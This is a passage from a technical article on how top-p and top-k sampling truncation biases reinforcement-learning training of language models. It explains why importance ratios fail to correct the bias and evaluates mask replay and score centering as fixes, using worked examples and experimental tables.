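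A comparison from outside the group comes from TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library. In October 2026, its contributors merged a change that renormalises the learner's probabilities over the tokens that survive truncation. As Wang and colleagues report the accompanying test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps under three settings, and these were the average entropies over the last 20 steps:

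| Setting | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 and top-k 512, learner not renormalised | 3.63 |
| Top-p 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Learner renormalised over the kept set | 0.54 |

Each setting had only one run, so the order of the last two means little. A fivefold difference is much harder to attribute to chance, particularly as it resembles the runaway at 2B. The first run already applied importance ratios, so it was uncorrected only in that the learner still used the full vocabulary. It also shows that even a generous top-k limit gives little protection once the policy starts to flatten.

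### Longer training, larger models and other tasks

Short experiments can miss the damage. The 2B runs with the adjusted baseline improved from about 46% to 55.7% by step 25, then fell to 23.0% by step 50. Microsoft AI describes a similar problem with its numerical mismatch. Going back to a checkpoint from before a collapse often did not help, because the instability had entered the parameters many steps earlier.

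Marek and Ryabinin found that other kinds of mismatch also led to earlier collapse as they became more severe. When they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with fixed random noise added to the sampler's weights, the methods that collapsed did so earlier as the noise grew. In one case, collapse came at about step 160, then 80, then 20 as the noise rose through three levels. They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on rollouts from a sampler with reduced numerical precision. With 8-bit numbers, uncorrected policy gradient remained stable for 800 steps and reached 58% training accuracy. When they also cut the precision of the engine's stored attention data to 4 bits, training collapsed within 200 steps.

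Some mismatch is therefore tolerable for hundreds of steps. Marek and Ryabinin suspect that a mild mismatch just takes longer to cause trouble, but their 800-step run doesn't settle whether it does. The mismatch from truncation is not especially mild. With truncation switched off, Yang and colleagues measured a KL divergence between the learner and the engine on the order of 0.001 nats per token, about a tenth of what truncation with a kept mass of 0.99 produces by itself.

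Lowering the sampling temperature can also cause trouble, even though it removes no tokens. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics with rollouts from a copy of the model that went many steps between weight updates. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.8 kept training stable when importance weights accounted for the change. When they did not, training still collapsed, but later. The runs combined stale weights with a lower temperature, so they can't show how much harm the temperature did by itself.

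Many uncorrected runs presumably finish without incident. Wang and colleagues found 55 published training recipes that disclose their sampler, and seven of them used truncation or an unapplied temperature without correcting for the mismatch. Those seven projects still produced models that their teams chose to write about. But teams rarely publish the runs they abandon, so this count can't be used to estimate how often uncorrected runs fail.

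The controlled experiments at 2B, 7B and 9B used only mathematics problems with an automatic check of the final answer, and the drift could differ on other tasks. The next token is often nearly certain in mathematics, but fiction and open conversation have many more positions where dozens of continuations are reasonable. Top-k 20 would discard far more probability there, so the drift could well be larger. The relation between length and reward may also change, and with it the net advantage. If a task has short answers or rewards thorough ones, the push away from the sampler would be smaller or would become a pull towards it.

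## Why do importance ratios not repair truncation?

Importance ratios fail under truncation because they can only reweight tokens that the sampler produced, while the missing part of the gradient belongs to tokens that it never produces. They are a sound correction for stale weights, an unapplied temperature and rounding differences.

### What exact ratios achieve

Let $A_v$ be the average advantage of responses that continue with token $v$ at some prefix. If we weight each sampled token's score by $\pi_v/\mu_v$, the sampler's probability cancels:

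$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi_v}{\mu_v} A_v \nabla\log\pi_v\Big] = \sum_v \pi_v A_v \nabla\log\pi_v$$

If the sampler has full support, the right-hand side is the update that exact sampling would give at this prefix, so there is no drift for any baseline. Marek and Ryabinin note that their correction, score centering, has nothing to subtract when importance sampling is exact.

A ratio for a single token corrects only the choice of that token. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ratio does not change how often each prefix appears in the data. Correcting those frequencies too requires the product of the ratios over the response. But drift arises separately at each prefix, so exact token-level ratios are enough to remove it.

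The usual objection to exact ratios is noise. If the engine gives a token a much lower probability than the learner does, the token is rarely sampled but gets a very large weight when it is. Yu and colleagues measured the disagreement between engine and learner in a trained mixture-of-experts model, and their variance bound for exact ratios was more than twenty times as large as the bound without correction. Truncation by itself doesn't cause this problem, because its ratios never exceed one.

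### The discarded tokens' share

Under truncation every kept token has the ratio $\pi(S)$, and the weighted average covers only the kept set:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\pi(S)\, A_v \nabla\log\pi_v\big] = \sum_{v \in S} \pi_v A_v \nabla\log\pi_v$$

This is the kept tokens' share of the true gradient. It omits the discarded tokens' share, $\sum_{v \notin S} \pi_v A_v \nabla\log\pi_v$, and how much this omission matters depends on the advantages those tokens would have received.

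In the five-token example, the ratio is 0.92 for A, B and C. The table gives the expected logit updates in two cases. In the first, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for the other tokens, with no baseline. In the second, every token has an advantage of 1.

| Token | Reward for A: true | Reward for A: weighted | Constant advantage: true | Constant advantage: unweighted | Constant advantage: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
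| A | +0.250 | +0.250 | 0 | +0.043 | +0.040 |
| B | −0.150 | −0.150 | 0 | +0.026 | +0.024 |
| C | −0.060 | −0.060 | 0 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| D | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0 | −0.050 | −0.046 |
| E | −0.015 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.030 | −0.028 |

In the first case, the ratio recovers the true gradient exactly because the discarded tokens contribute nothing to it. In the second case, the true gradient is zero, but the ratio leaves 92% of the drift, which only samples of D and E could cancel.

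The first case is rare in practice because most recipes subtract a baseline. With the group mean as the baseline and a large group of one-token responses, the weighted update becomes +0.228, −0.163 and −0.065 for A, B and C, and zero for D and E. Both its size and its direction are now wrong, because D and E should have negative advantages once the baseline is subtracted.

Wang and colleagues prove that no other weights can remove the drift either. Suppose the advantage is constant and each kept token $v$ gets any weight $w_v$, positive or negative. Then D's logit changes by −0.05 times the sum of $\mu_v w_v$ over the kept tokens, so removing the drift requires that sum to be zero. But if the sum is zero, each kept token's own logit changes by exactly $\mu_v w_v$, so each of those terms must also be zero. The drift therefore disappears only when every weight is zero, which also removes the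 learning signal.

The ratio shrinks the drift at each prefix by the discarded fraction, which is typically about 1% at first and grows if the policy flattens. In the earlier two-level model of top-k sampling, the runaway still happens with exact ratios, but the discarded mass takes 13% longer to rise from 3% to 50%.

### Log-probabilities before and after truncation

The ratio must use the probability with which the engine actually drew the token, which for B is 0.326. According to the vLLM user guide, the engine by default returns log-probabilities computed from the model's raw output, before temperature, top-k and top-p. For B, both the engine and the learner therefore give log 0.30, and the ratio is one. A team can then turn on an importance-sampling correction, find that nearly all its weights equal one and wrongly conclude that it has no mismatch.

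With `--logprobs-mode` set to `processed_logprobs`, vLLM returns the log-probabilities after truncation instead. When Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated importance sampling, which the next subsection describes, vLLM had no direct way to return the adjusted probabilities, so they had to patch it.

Some trainers never use the engine's log-probabilities. Instead, they recompute the "old" probabilities with the learner at the start of each batch and use those in the ratio's denominator, so the ratio starts at one regardless of how the engine sampled. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the documentation of a correction module in the training framework verl, lists this as a common implementation mistake. The module's default mode distinguishes three policies: the one that generated the text, the learner's copy at the start of the batch, and the one being updated.

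Logging the right probabilities makes the mismatch visible, but several standard diagnostics assume full support and misread it. This is what the formulas in Li's guide would give on average in the five-token example, where the true KL divergence is 0.083 nats:

| Diagnostic | With full support | Logged after truncation | Logged before truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| KL, direct estimate | the true KL | 0.083 | 0 |
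| KL, "K3" estimate | the true KL | 0.003 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | zero or more | −0.154 | 0 |

The K3 estimate averages $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the ratio. With full support, $r$ averages one, so the first two terms cancel, leaving the KL divergence. Under truncation they don't cancel, and the estimate is 200 times too small when the kept mass is 0.99. The chi-squared diagnostic averages $r^2 - 1$. Li's guide describes it as never negative, so a persistently negative value is a sign of missing support.

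The mean ratio is the simplest check for truncation. If the engine and learner otherwise agree, its shortfall from one is the average probability mass that truncation discards. The guide's sample code for automatic warnings accepts any mean between 0.5 and 2, so it wouldn't catch this shortfall. The module can't correct for truncation because it only reweights or rejects the tokens it receives, although the guide says it corrects "ANY distribution shift between data collection and training".

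### Capped, masked and clipped ratios

Practical methods limit the importance ratio to control noise, but most of these limits have little effect under top-p because the ratios lie between $p$ and one.

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the ratio at a fixed maximum, which is 2 by default in verl. Here "truncated" refers to the weight, not to top-p. The workshop paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* presents TIS as a fix for differences between engine and learner, including those from running the engine at reduced precision. These differences raise some ratios and lower others, so some can exceed the cap. With top-p truncation alone, no ratio reaches the cap, and TIS gives the same update as exact ratios. The calibrated importance sampling that Yu and colleagues propose also leaves the update unchanged in this case, because its cap tightens as the learner becomes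 more confident in a token but never falls below one.

Masked variants such as IcePop set a token's weight to zero when its ratio falls outside an interval, which might be 0.5 to 5. All kept tokens at a prefix share one ratio, so the mask accepts or rejects them together. Under top-p 0.95 alone, it rejects nothing. Under top-k, it would reject every token at prefixes where truncation discarded more than half the probability, removing the learning signal there along with the drift.

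Li's module can also rescale the weights so that they average one within a batch. If the kept mass were uniformly 0.92, this rescaling would return every weight to one and restore the full drift.

The effect of PPO's clipping depends on which probabilities go in the denominator of the importance ratio. If they are the truncated sampler's, the ratio at the first update equals the kept tokens' total probability before renormalization. Under top-p 0.95 alone, that is at least 0.95, well above the usual lower clipping limit of 0.8. Under top-k, it falls below 0.8 at prefixes where more than 20% of the probability is outside the kept set. In principle, clipping would then block updates from negative advantages at those prefixes while letting updates from positive advantages through.

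If the denominator comes from the learner's own full softmax, the ratio starts at one and measures only how far the policy has moved since. Clipping can then create a drift of its own, as Wang and colleagues show. Suppose an older full-softmax policy generated the text, the current policy is the one in the five-token example, and only B's ratio has passed 1.2. With a constant advantage of 1, draws of B no longer contribute to the update, but draws of the other tokens still lower B's logit. The expected update is −0.21 for B and +0.15 for A, with smaller increases for the rest. Clipped tokens are missing from the average just as truncated ones are, and the effect on entropy depends on which tokens are clipped.

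### Ratios over whole responses

Some methods compute one weight per response. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) as a variant of GRPO that does this. The exact ratio for a complete response is the product of the probability mass that nucleus sampling keeps at each token. Weighting by this ratio recovers the part of the true gradient that comes from responses nucleus sampling can still produce. This equals the full gradient if every discarded response would have earned zero reward and there is no baseline, but otherwise it can be worse than no correction.

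Wang and colleagues give an example with two tokens and a constant advantage of 1. The engine samples the first token without truncation from two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The second token's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 if the first draw is the 0.8 option, and 0.99 and 0.01 if it is the 0.2 option. The engine always picks the more likely second token. The true gradient is zero. The table shows how much each position contributes to the first-order change in entropy per unit of step size.

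| Weights | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.0080 | −0.0080 |
| Exact token ratios | 0 | −0.0042 | −0.0042 |
| Exact response ratio | +0.0341 | −0.0042 | +0.0299 |

Token ratios halve the drift here because the kept mass on the common branch is only 0.51. The response ratio reverses the drift's sign because it multiplies the advantage by 0.51 after the first outcome and by 0.99 after the second. The update then raises the probability of the rarer outcome as if it were better, making the two outcomes more equally likely when the choice between them needed no correction. The 49% of exact samples from the common branch that the engine discards would have made up the difference.

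The product is also impractical for long responses. One of verl's presets rejects responses whose product falls outside 0.5 to 2. With a kept mass of 0.99 per token and correctly logged probabilities, it would reject every response longer than 68 tokens, so the run would learn nothing from long responses. With vLLM's default logging, the products would be near one and the preset would accept those responses.

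### The tests at 2B

Wang and colleagues tested importance ratios in their 15-step runs on Qwen3.5-2B, using top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95 and two or three seeds per setting. The measure is again the difference in entropy slope between masking over-length responses and counting them as failures. Without correction, this difference was 0.0213 nats per step.

| Correction | Share of the difference left |
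|---|---|
| Exact token ratios, one update per batch | 98% |
| The same ratios inside the clipped objective | 103% |
| Clipping against the learner's own probabilities, four updates per batch | about 700% |

The mean kept mass in these runs was 0.99, so the theory predicts that exact ratios leave about 99% of the uncorrected difference. That difference ranged from 20.5 to 22.0 across seeds. The differences remaining after the two corrections, 98% and 103% of the uncorrected one, both fall within that range, so neither correction had a detectable effect.

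The third row shows the change per batch in the four-step runs described earlier, which used two seeds. On average, each of the four updates produced about 1.7 times as much drift as an update in the single-update runs. The excess may arise because the sharpness gap grows as entropy rises, though Wang and colleagues did not isolate a cause. Clipping did not hold the drift back, even though some log-ratios reached about 0.5 within a batch. Under exact sampling, the same four updates produced 1% as much drift, so the drift that clipping creates by itself was negligible here.

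These runs were short and used one model, and the policy stayed in a range where truncation removed little probability. They can't show whether clipping against the truncated distribution would eventually limit a push under top-k. The single 300-step TRL run described earlier also used ratios against the truncated distribution, and those ratios did not keep the policy's entropy down.

### Mismatches that ratios do correct

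Temperature sampling is a good comparison because every token can still be sampled. If we sample the five-token example at $T = 0.5$, the importance ratios are 0.72 for A, 1.19 for B, 2.98 for C, 7.2 for D and 11.9 for E. The table shows the total drift caused by a constant advantage of 1, measured as the sum of the absolute logit changes.

| Sampler | No weights | Exact ratios | Ratios capped at 2 |
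|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.160 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.397 | 0 | 0.161 |

Exact ratios remove all the drift that the lower temperature causes. Capping them brings some of it back because C, D and E no longer get their full weight. Marek and Ryabinin describe this as a general drawback of capping or masking ratios.

In their experiments, capped ratios helped in some settings but not others. In the 30B runs described earlier, TIS stayed stable with the 4-bit attention cache that made uncorrected training collapse, and it reached 51% training accuracy. A masked version collapsed late in the run. With a coarser number format, TIS ended at only 12%. Training with PPO's clipping did not collapse on a 0.6-billion-parameter model whose engine received new weights only every 64 steps, but it did collapse when the mismatch came from reduced precision. They attribute this to clipping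 being designed for ratios that change because the policy has been updated.

Wang and colleagues used a simulation to separate the effect of staleness from that of truncation. They reused the artificial task described earlier and generated the responses with a policy from several steps before. Without importance ratios, the policy moved towards that older copy when the net advantage was positive and away from it when the net advantage was negative, in at least 99.5% of steps. These shifts had no consistent effect on entropy, because the older copy can be sharper or flatter than the current policy.

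They then added clipped importance ratios, computed against the older policy's full softmax, and measured the slope of entropy's response to the net advantage. A slope of zero would mean that the baseline no longer affects entropy.

| Lag in steps | Slope with truncated sampling |
|---|---|
| None | −0.297 |
| 2 | −0.290 |
| 8 | −0.301 |
| 32 | −0.246 |

Under exact sampling, the slope stayed between −0.002 and +0.005 for lags from 2 to 32, so the ratios removed the effect of staleness. Under truncation, the ratios left almost all of that effect at short lags and more than 80% at the longest.

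Using the truncated probabilities in the denominator would not have changed this much. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the text with truncation, the exact ratio for a kept token is

$$\frac{\pi_v}{\mu_v} = \frac{\pi_v}{\pi_{\text{old},v}}\;\pi_{\text{old}}(S)$$

The first factor varies between tokens and corrects for the change in weights. The second is the same for every token kept at a given prefix, so it only scales the update, as it does when the weights are current.

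## How does replaying the sampling mask remove the bias?

Mask replay removes the bias by changing the learner's distribution instead of reweighting the samples. The engine records which tokens truncation kept at each position, and the learner computes its probabilities over only those tokens. The learner therefore differentiates the same distribution that the engine sampled from, so the expected score is zero again and the drift disappears.

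### Applying the recorded set

At each position of a rollout, the method has four steps:

1. The engine truncates the distribution, draws a token and records the kept set $S$.
2. The learner computes logits for the whole vocabulary and divides them by the sampling temperature, if it isn't one.
3. The learner sets the logit of every token outside $S$ to minus infinity.
4. The learner applies the softmax and uses the result for the log-probability, the gradient and any importance ratio.

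The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the excluded tokens get zero probability and their logits get no gradient. At temperature one, the log-probability of a kept token becomes

$$\log \mu_v = z_v - \log \sum_{w \in S} e^{z_w} = \log \pi_v - \log \pi(S)$$

These probabilities add up to one over $S$ whatever the parameters are. The identity that makes a constant reward harmless under exact sampling therefore holds for the truncated distribution too:

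$$\sum_{v \in S} \mu_v \nabla \log \mu_v = \nabla \sum_{v \in S} \mu_v = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In the five-token example, the learner now gives A, B and C the engine's probabilities of 0.543, 0.326 and 0.130. The table shows how each draw changes the logits when the advantage is 1.

| Token drawn | Share of draws | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54.3% | +0.457 | −0.326 | −0.130 | 0 | 0 |
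| B | 32.6% | −0.543 | +0.674 | −0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 13.0% | −0.543 | −0.326 | +0.870 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the mask, every one of these draws would also lower the logits of D and E.

Because the average is zero at every prefix, subtracting a baseline no longer changes the expected update. If A earns a reward of 1 and B and C earn 0, the expected changes are +0.248, −0.177 and −0.071 for A, B and C, whether the baseline is 0 or 0.8. In the earlier example with first tokens X and Y, the second token's expected update is now zero after either one.

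Wang and colleagues prove that replaying the sampling mask removes both parts of the drift's effect on entropy, the net-advantage term and the gap covariance. They also show that the masked score equals the score produced by score centering. Entropy can still change as the policy learns from rewards, just as it does under exact sampling.

### Ratios and penalties on the kept set

A system that trains on stale rollouts, or takes several steps per batch, still needs importance ratios. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek-AI objects that truncation gives the old and current policies different sets of possible actions, which violates the principles of importance sampling. Under mask replay, both probabilities in the ratio cover the same tokens:

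$$\frac{\pi_v / \pi(S)}{\pi_{\text{old},v} / \pi_{\text{old}}(S)}$$

With the mask replayed, the importance ratio is one for every kept token at the first update, provided the sampler uses the current weights. The ratio's average under the sampling distribution stays at one as the policy changes, so the K3 estimate and the other diagnostics that truncation had distorted become valid again.

The denominator of the importance ratio must be the engine's probability after truncation. By default, vLLM logs the probability before truncation, which is 0.30 for B. The masked learner computes 0.326, so the ratio would be 1.087 instead of 1. All kept tokens at a prefix share this error, so it rescales the update at that prefix without bringing back the drift. Under top-k, however, the ratio would exceed PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 wherever the kept mass is below 0.83, and clipping would then block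 updates from responses with positive advantage.

The mask corrects only for truncation, so the ratio still has to account for stale weights. Rounding differences also remain. *Sampler Replay* addresses these by also replaying the sampler's logits and hidden states. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit sampler, replaying both worked better than replaying either one alone.

Mask replay also changes the sampled KL penalty. In the earlier example, the true divergence from the reference model was 0.056 nats, but the estimate from truncated samples averaged −0.063. If the learner uses the masked log-probability for the policy and the full softmax for the reference, the estimate averages $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is 0.021 nats. This divergence can't be negative, so the penalty no longer becomes a bonus on average. But it doesn't depend on the logits of D and E,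 the two tokens whose probability grew, so the penalty doesn't push their probabilities back towards the reference.

### From NLPO to current systems

Top-p masks appeared in policy-gradient training several years before mask replay. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) suspected that the large vocabularies of language models, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, were a core cause of unstable training. They proposed natural language policy optimisation (NLPO), which adds a mask to PPO. NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy, updated only at intervals, and the current policy may sample only from tokens in that copy's top-p nucleus. They found NLPO more stable than PPO, and better in both automatic and human evaluations.

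NLPO applies the mask when it draws tokens, but the importance ratio in the published pseudocode has no mask in its numerator or denominator. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would still differentiate the full softmax, so the learner would not match the sampler. Ramamurthy and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of actions the policy had to consider, not to correct this mismatch.

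DeepSeek-AI described the learner's half of the method in December 2025 as "Keep Sampling Mask". It saves the truncation masks when the old policy generates text and applies them to the current policy during training. A companion technique, "Keep Routing", saves and reuses the choice of sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. The only evidence for the sampling mask is a qualitative observation that top-p sampling with mask replay kept the model's responses in a consistent language.

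Microsoft AI adopted the method from DeepSeek-AI for MAI-Thinking-1 and reports that it "substantially reduces policy divergence". Later in 2026, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* described the same technique for two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with about a trillion parameters. Wang and colleagues list Cognition's coding model SWE-1.7, from July 2026, among the systems that use it. Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng has since used the method to train agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard (*NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026).

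These reports show that mask replay is practical at very large scale. They are much weaker evidence of how much it helps, because each system changed many other things at once. Xiaomi's models, for example, improved steadily on coding tasks during training, but Xiaomi also replayed the expert routing, froze the part of the network that chooses experts and introduced a new grading method.

### The cost of storing masks

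Microsoft AI describes having to store and replay the masks as the method's drawback. It found that a higher threshold improves exploration but increases the overhead of transferring the masks, and chose $p = 0.97$ as a compromise.

The storage the masks need depends mainly on their format. The simplest format is a bitmap with one bit for every token in the vocabulary. MAI-Thinking-1 has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens, so a bitmap takes about 25 kilobytes per position. Its longest responses have 128,000 tokens, so the bitmaps for one of them would take 3.2 gigabytes. A list of the kept tokens is far smaller. If the average nucleus has five tokens and each entry takes four bytes, the lists for the same response need about 2.6 megabytes.

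Xiaomi uses both formats. The engine sends a full-width bitmap from the GPU to the CPU, because its fixed shape lets the transfer run without either processor waiting for the other. The bitmap can also represent a kept set of any size. After the transfer, the system stores only lists of the kept tokens. These lists average fewer than five tokens at $p = 0.97$, and Xiaomi describes the overhead as negligible.

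Even at Xiaomi's scale, the lists are manageable. Each training step uses up to 3.7 billion tokens, and at 20 bytes per token the lists would take at most 74 gigabytes, spread over thousands of GPUs. In multi-turn tasks, the engine keeps the lists in its cache and sends them only when the rollout is complete, which avoids many small transfers.

The lists average five tokens because the model puts nearly all of its probability on one token at most positions. They would grow if the policy became flatter, so tasks with more plausible next tokens would need more storage at the same threshold.

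### Stored and recomputed sets

A learner can also avoid storing the mask by applying the engine's truncation rule to its own logits. It then has to filter the whole vocabulary at every position. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.logits sampling utils*, from the NeMo-RL library, notes that this filtering can run out of memory with a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and many positions. The library's function therefore processes the positions in chunks.

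Wang and colleagues recomputed the kept set in their experiments. About 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set because of numerical differences. Masking those tokens would have made their log-probability minus infinity, so the learner added the sampled token to the set whenever it was missing.

This repair prevents infinite values but leaves a small bias. Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 and four tokens have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.04. The first two add up to exactly the threshold, so a rounding difference decides whether the third token, C, survives. Two errors are possible:

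- **The engine keeps C and the learner drops it.** When the engine draws C, the learner adds C back and raises its logit. When the engine draws another token, C is missing from the learner's set, so its logit doesn't fall. With a constant advantage of 1, C's logit rises by 0.059 per draw on average.
- **The engine drops C and the learner keeps it.** The engine never draws C, so every draw lowers its logit, by 0.063.

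The second error doesn't contribute to the 0.06%, because every sampled token lies inside the learner's set. The first contributes only when the engine draws the borderline token. The two kept sets must therefore differ at more than 0.06% of positions, although the training results below suggest that the mismatch did little harm.

Those runs trained once on each batch. When the weights are stale or the learner uses a batch several times, the recomputed nucleus differs from the stored one because the policy has changed. Suppose the five-token policy flattens to 0.46, 0.28, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05 after the engine has drawn its samples. The recomputed nucleus contains A, B, C and D, but the engine could not have drawn D. With a constant advantage of 1, the original truncation bias returns and lowers D's logit by 0.086 per draw on average, even with exact importance ratios. With the stored nucleus,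 D's logit doesn't change, and the ratios bring the average update for A, B and C to exactly zero.

If the policy has sharpened instead, the recomputed nucleus may contain only A and B. The learner can then give samples of C zero weight, which is valid if the ratios are exact but discards data, or add C back, which introduces the bias described above.

Storing the set is therefore safer for asynchronous systems. MAI-Thinking-1's rollouts, for example, could be 40 gradient steps old, so recomputed sets could have differed substantially from the originals. Yang and colleagues' correction uses logits from the current policy and the nucleus from the rollout. Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng likewise replays the recorded token identities instead of building a new nucleus from the learner's current logits. With a stored set, the learner also doesn't need to reproduce the engine's exact rule, including the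 order in which it applies top-k and top-p.

### Results of renormalised runs

Wang and colleagues made the controlled measurements, using a learner that renormalised over recomputed sets. They first repeated the 15-step experiments on Qwen3.5-2B with top-k 20, top-p 0.95 and three seeds. The table shows the change in entropy per step, in thousandths of a nat, for the two ways of treating over-length responses.

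| Sampler and learner | Over-length responses masked | Over-length responses failed |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, uncorrected | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Truncated, renormalised | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Exact sampling | −0.4 | −1.1 |

The engine truncated in the same way in the first two rows, so truncated text alone doesn't cause the entropy changes. They occur only when the learner differentiates a distribution other than the one the engine sampled from. The same kind of correction worked about as well for temperature. When the engine sampled at 0.7 without truncation, dividing the learner's logits by 0.7 reduced the difference between the two treatments to 2% of its uncorrected size.

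Entropy also stayed bounded over 100 steps. The comparison below uses exact sampling with the length-adjusted baseline, and each row shows accuracy averaged over two seeds.

| Setting | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy, step 25 | Step 50 | Step 75 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, renormalised | 0.26 and 0.21 | 55.9% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 69.2% |
| Exact sampling | 0.26 and 0.22 | 58.4% | 65.7% | 67.2% | 69.7% |

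Entropy started at 0.30 nats in both settings. The uncorrected runs that counted over-length responses as failures had collapsed by step 50. The renormalised runs were slightly behind exact sampling at first, but with two seeds and 300 test problems, that difference could easily be noise.

On the 9-billion-parameter model, the renormalised learner reached 84.2% on held-out problems after ten steps, averaged over four seeds. This was 8.8 points above the uncorrected learner (95% interval 2.6 to 15.1), and the renormalised learner scored higher in every seed. It was also within one point of the exact-sampling learner on the held-out problems and all four public benchmarks. Entropy rose by 0.035 nats, compared with 0.215 without correction. The net advantage was about the same in both cases, −0.077 and −0.070, so the improvement didn't come from a change in the balance of positive and negative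 advantages.

As with the earlier 9B comparison, part of the gain may be recovery from the 20 uncorrected steps before the runs split.

No published experiment compares stored and recomputed sets directly. The closest evidence for a stored set is the TRL test described earlier, where the learner used the engine's candidate set, but that test had only one run per setting.

### Limits of training the truncated policy

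Mask replay follows the gradient of $J_\mu$, the truncated policy's average reward, so it suits a team that will use the model with the same sampling settings. Microsoft AI, for example, trained MAI-Thinking-1 with $p = 0.97$ and used the same threshold for most of its benchmarks.

Replaying the mask gives the model no learning signal at positions where the nucleus contains a single token. The masked softmax assigns that token a probability of one, so its score is zero whatever the reward. In the 9B rollouts discussed earlier, 60% of positions had a single-token nucleus.

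This matters most when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives a mistaken step a probability of 0.96 and $p$ is 0.95. Exact sampling would draw an alternative 4% of the time, and that alternative could lead to a correct answer. The masked learner makes no update at this prefix, so the mistake can become less likely only through updates at other prefixes, which share the same parameters. An uncorrected learner would lower the mistaken token's logit after a negative advantage, but it would do so whether the alternatives were better or worse. The 9B runs show no obvious loss of accuracy from the missing signal, though they lasted only ten steps.

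Discarded tokens can also change in probability without any evidence about their quality. In the five-token example, D and E together start with a probability of 0.08. After one expected step of size one, this falls to 0.074 if only A earns a reward and rises to 0.083 if only C does. In both cases the logits of D and E stay the same, and their probabilities change only because the logits of the kept tokens do. The usual entropy logs may not show such changes, because the entropy of the masked distribution doesn't depend on how much probability lies outside the kept set. In this example it is 0.96 nats, compared with 1.22 for the full policy.

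The gradient of $J_\mu$ also treats the kept set as fixed, so it omits the jump in average reward when a token enters or leaves the set. In the four-token example above, a tiny increase in the combined probability of A and B would cut C's sampling probability from 6% to zero. Each jump is rare, but over billions of tokens some prefixes will always be close to a threshold, and no experiment has measured their combined effect.

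If a user turns truncation off, responses will again contain tokens that the training sampler would have excluded. Training responses never included those tokens, so training never penalised the ones that lead to mistakes. Wang and colleagues evaluated all their 9B models with truncated sampling, so their results don't show how well a renormalised model performs without truncation.

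## Can the drift be subtracted instead?

The drift at a prefix is the mean advantage times the expected score under the sampler, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Score centering subtracts the expected score, which makes the second factor zero at every prefix. Other methods need less compute and change only the advantages. They can stop the drift from changing entropy overall, but they don't remove it from individual prefixes.

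### Centering the score

Marek and Ryabinin introduced score centering in September 2026. It replaces the score of the sampled token $y$ by

$$\nabla\log\pi_y - \bar g, \qquad \bar g = \sum_v \mu_v \nabla\log\pi_v$$

The average of this difference under the sampler is $\bar g - \bar g = 0$, so a constant advantage no longer moves the policy. The signal stays the same because subtracting a fixed vector from the scores doesn't change their covariance with the advantages. Unlike an importance ratio, the correction doesn't depend on which token the engine draws at a prefix, so it has no rare, very large values.

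Training software needs a loss to differentiate, and this one gives the centred update:

$$L = -A\Big(\log \pi_y - \sum_v \mathrm{sg}[\mu_v]\,\log\pi_v\Big)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the sampler's probabilities constant during differentiation. Differentiating the first term gives the sampled token's score, and differentiating the sum gives $\bar g$.

In the five-token example, a draw of B with an advantage of 1 normally changes the logits of A, B, C, D and E by −0.50, +0.70, −0.12, −0.05 and −0.03. The expected score for these tokens is +0.043, +0.026, +0.010, −0.05 and −0.03. Subtracting the expected score leaves changes of −0.543, +0.674 and −0.130 for A, B and C, and zero for D and E.

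### Approximating the sampler from 128 log-probabilities

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the learner needs the sampler's probability for every token at every position. Marek and Ryabinin calculate that these probabilities take up about 608 kilobytes per position for Qwen3's vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. A batch of 1,024 responses with 32,000 tokens each would need about 20 terabytes.

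Their engine therefore logs only the 128 most likely tokens, called the head $H$. For every other token, the learner uses its own probability, multiplied by a factor that makes the total equal one:

$$\hat\mu_v = \rho\,\pi_v \ \text{ for } v \notin H, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\mu(H)}{1-\pi(H)}$$

The tail then drops out of the calculation. Since $\sum_v \pi_v\nabla\log\pi_v$ is zero over the full vocabulary, its tail part equals minus its head part, and the expected score becomes

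$$\bar g \approx \sum_{v\in H} (\mu_v - \rho\,\pi_v)\,\nabla\log\pi_v$$

The learner now sums only 128 terms per position. Runs with this approximation took at most 1% longer than runs with other methods, and even 32 logged tokens worked as well as the full distribution in every setting tested.

A truncated sampler often has no tail. If the nucleus fits in the head, the logged probabilities add up to one, $\rho$ is zero and the formula is exact. The published code sets a minimum of one in a million for each tail mass to avoid dividing by zero, but this barely matters. In the five-token example, $\rho$ becomes 0.0000125 instead of zero.

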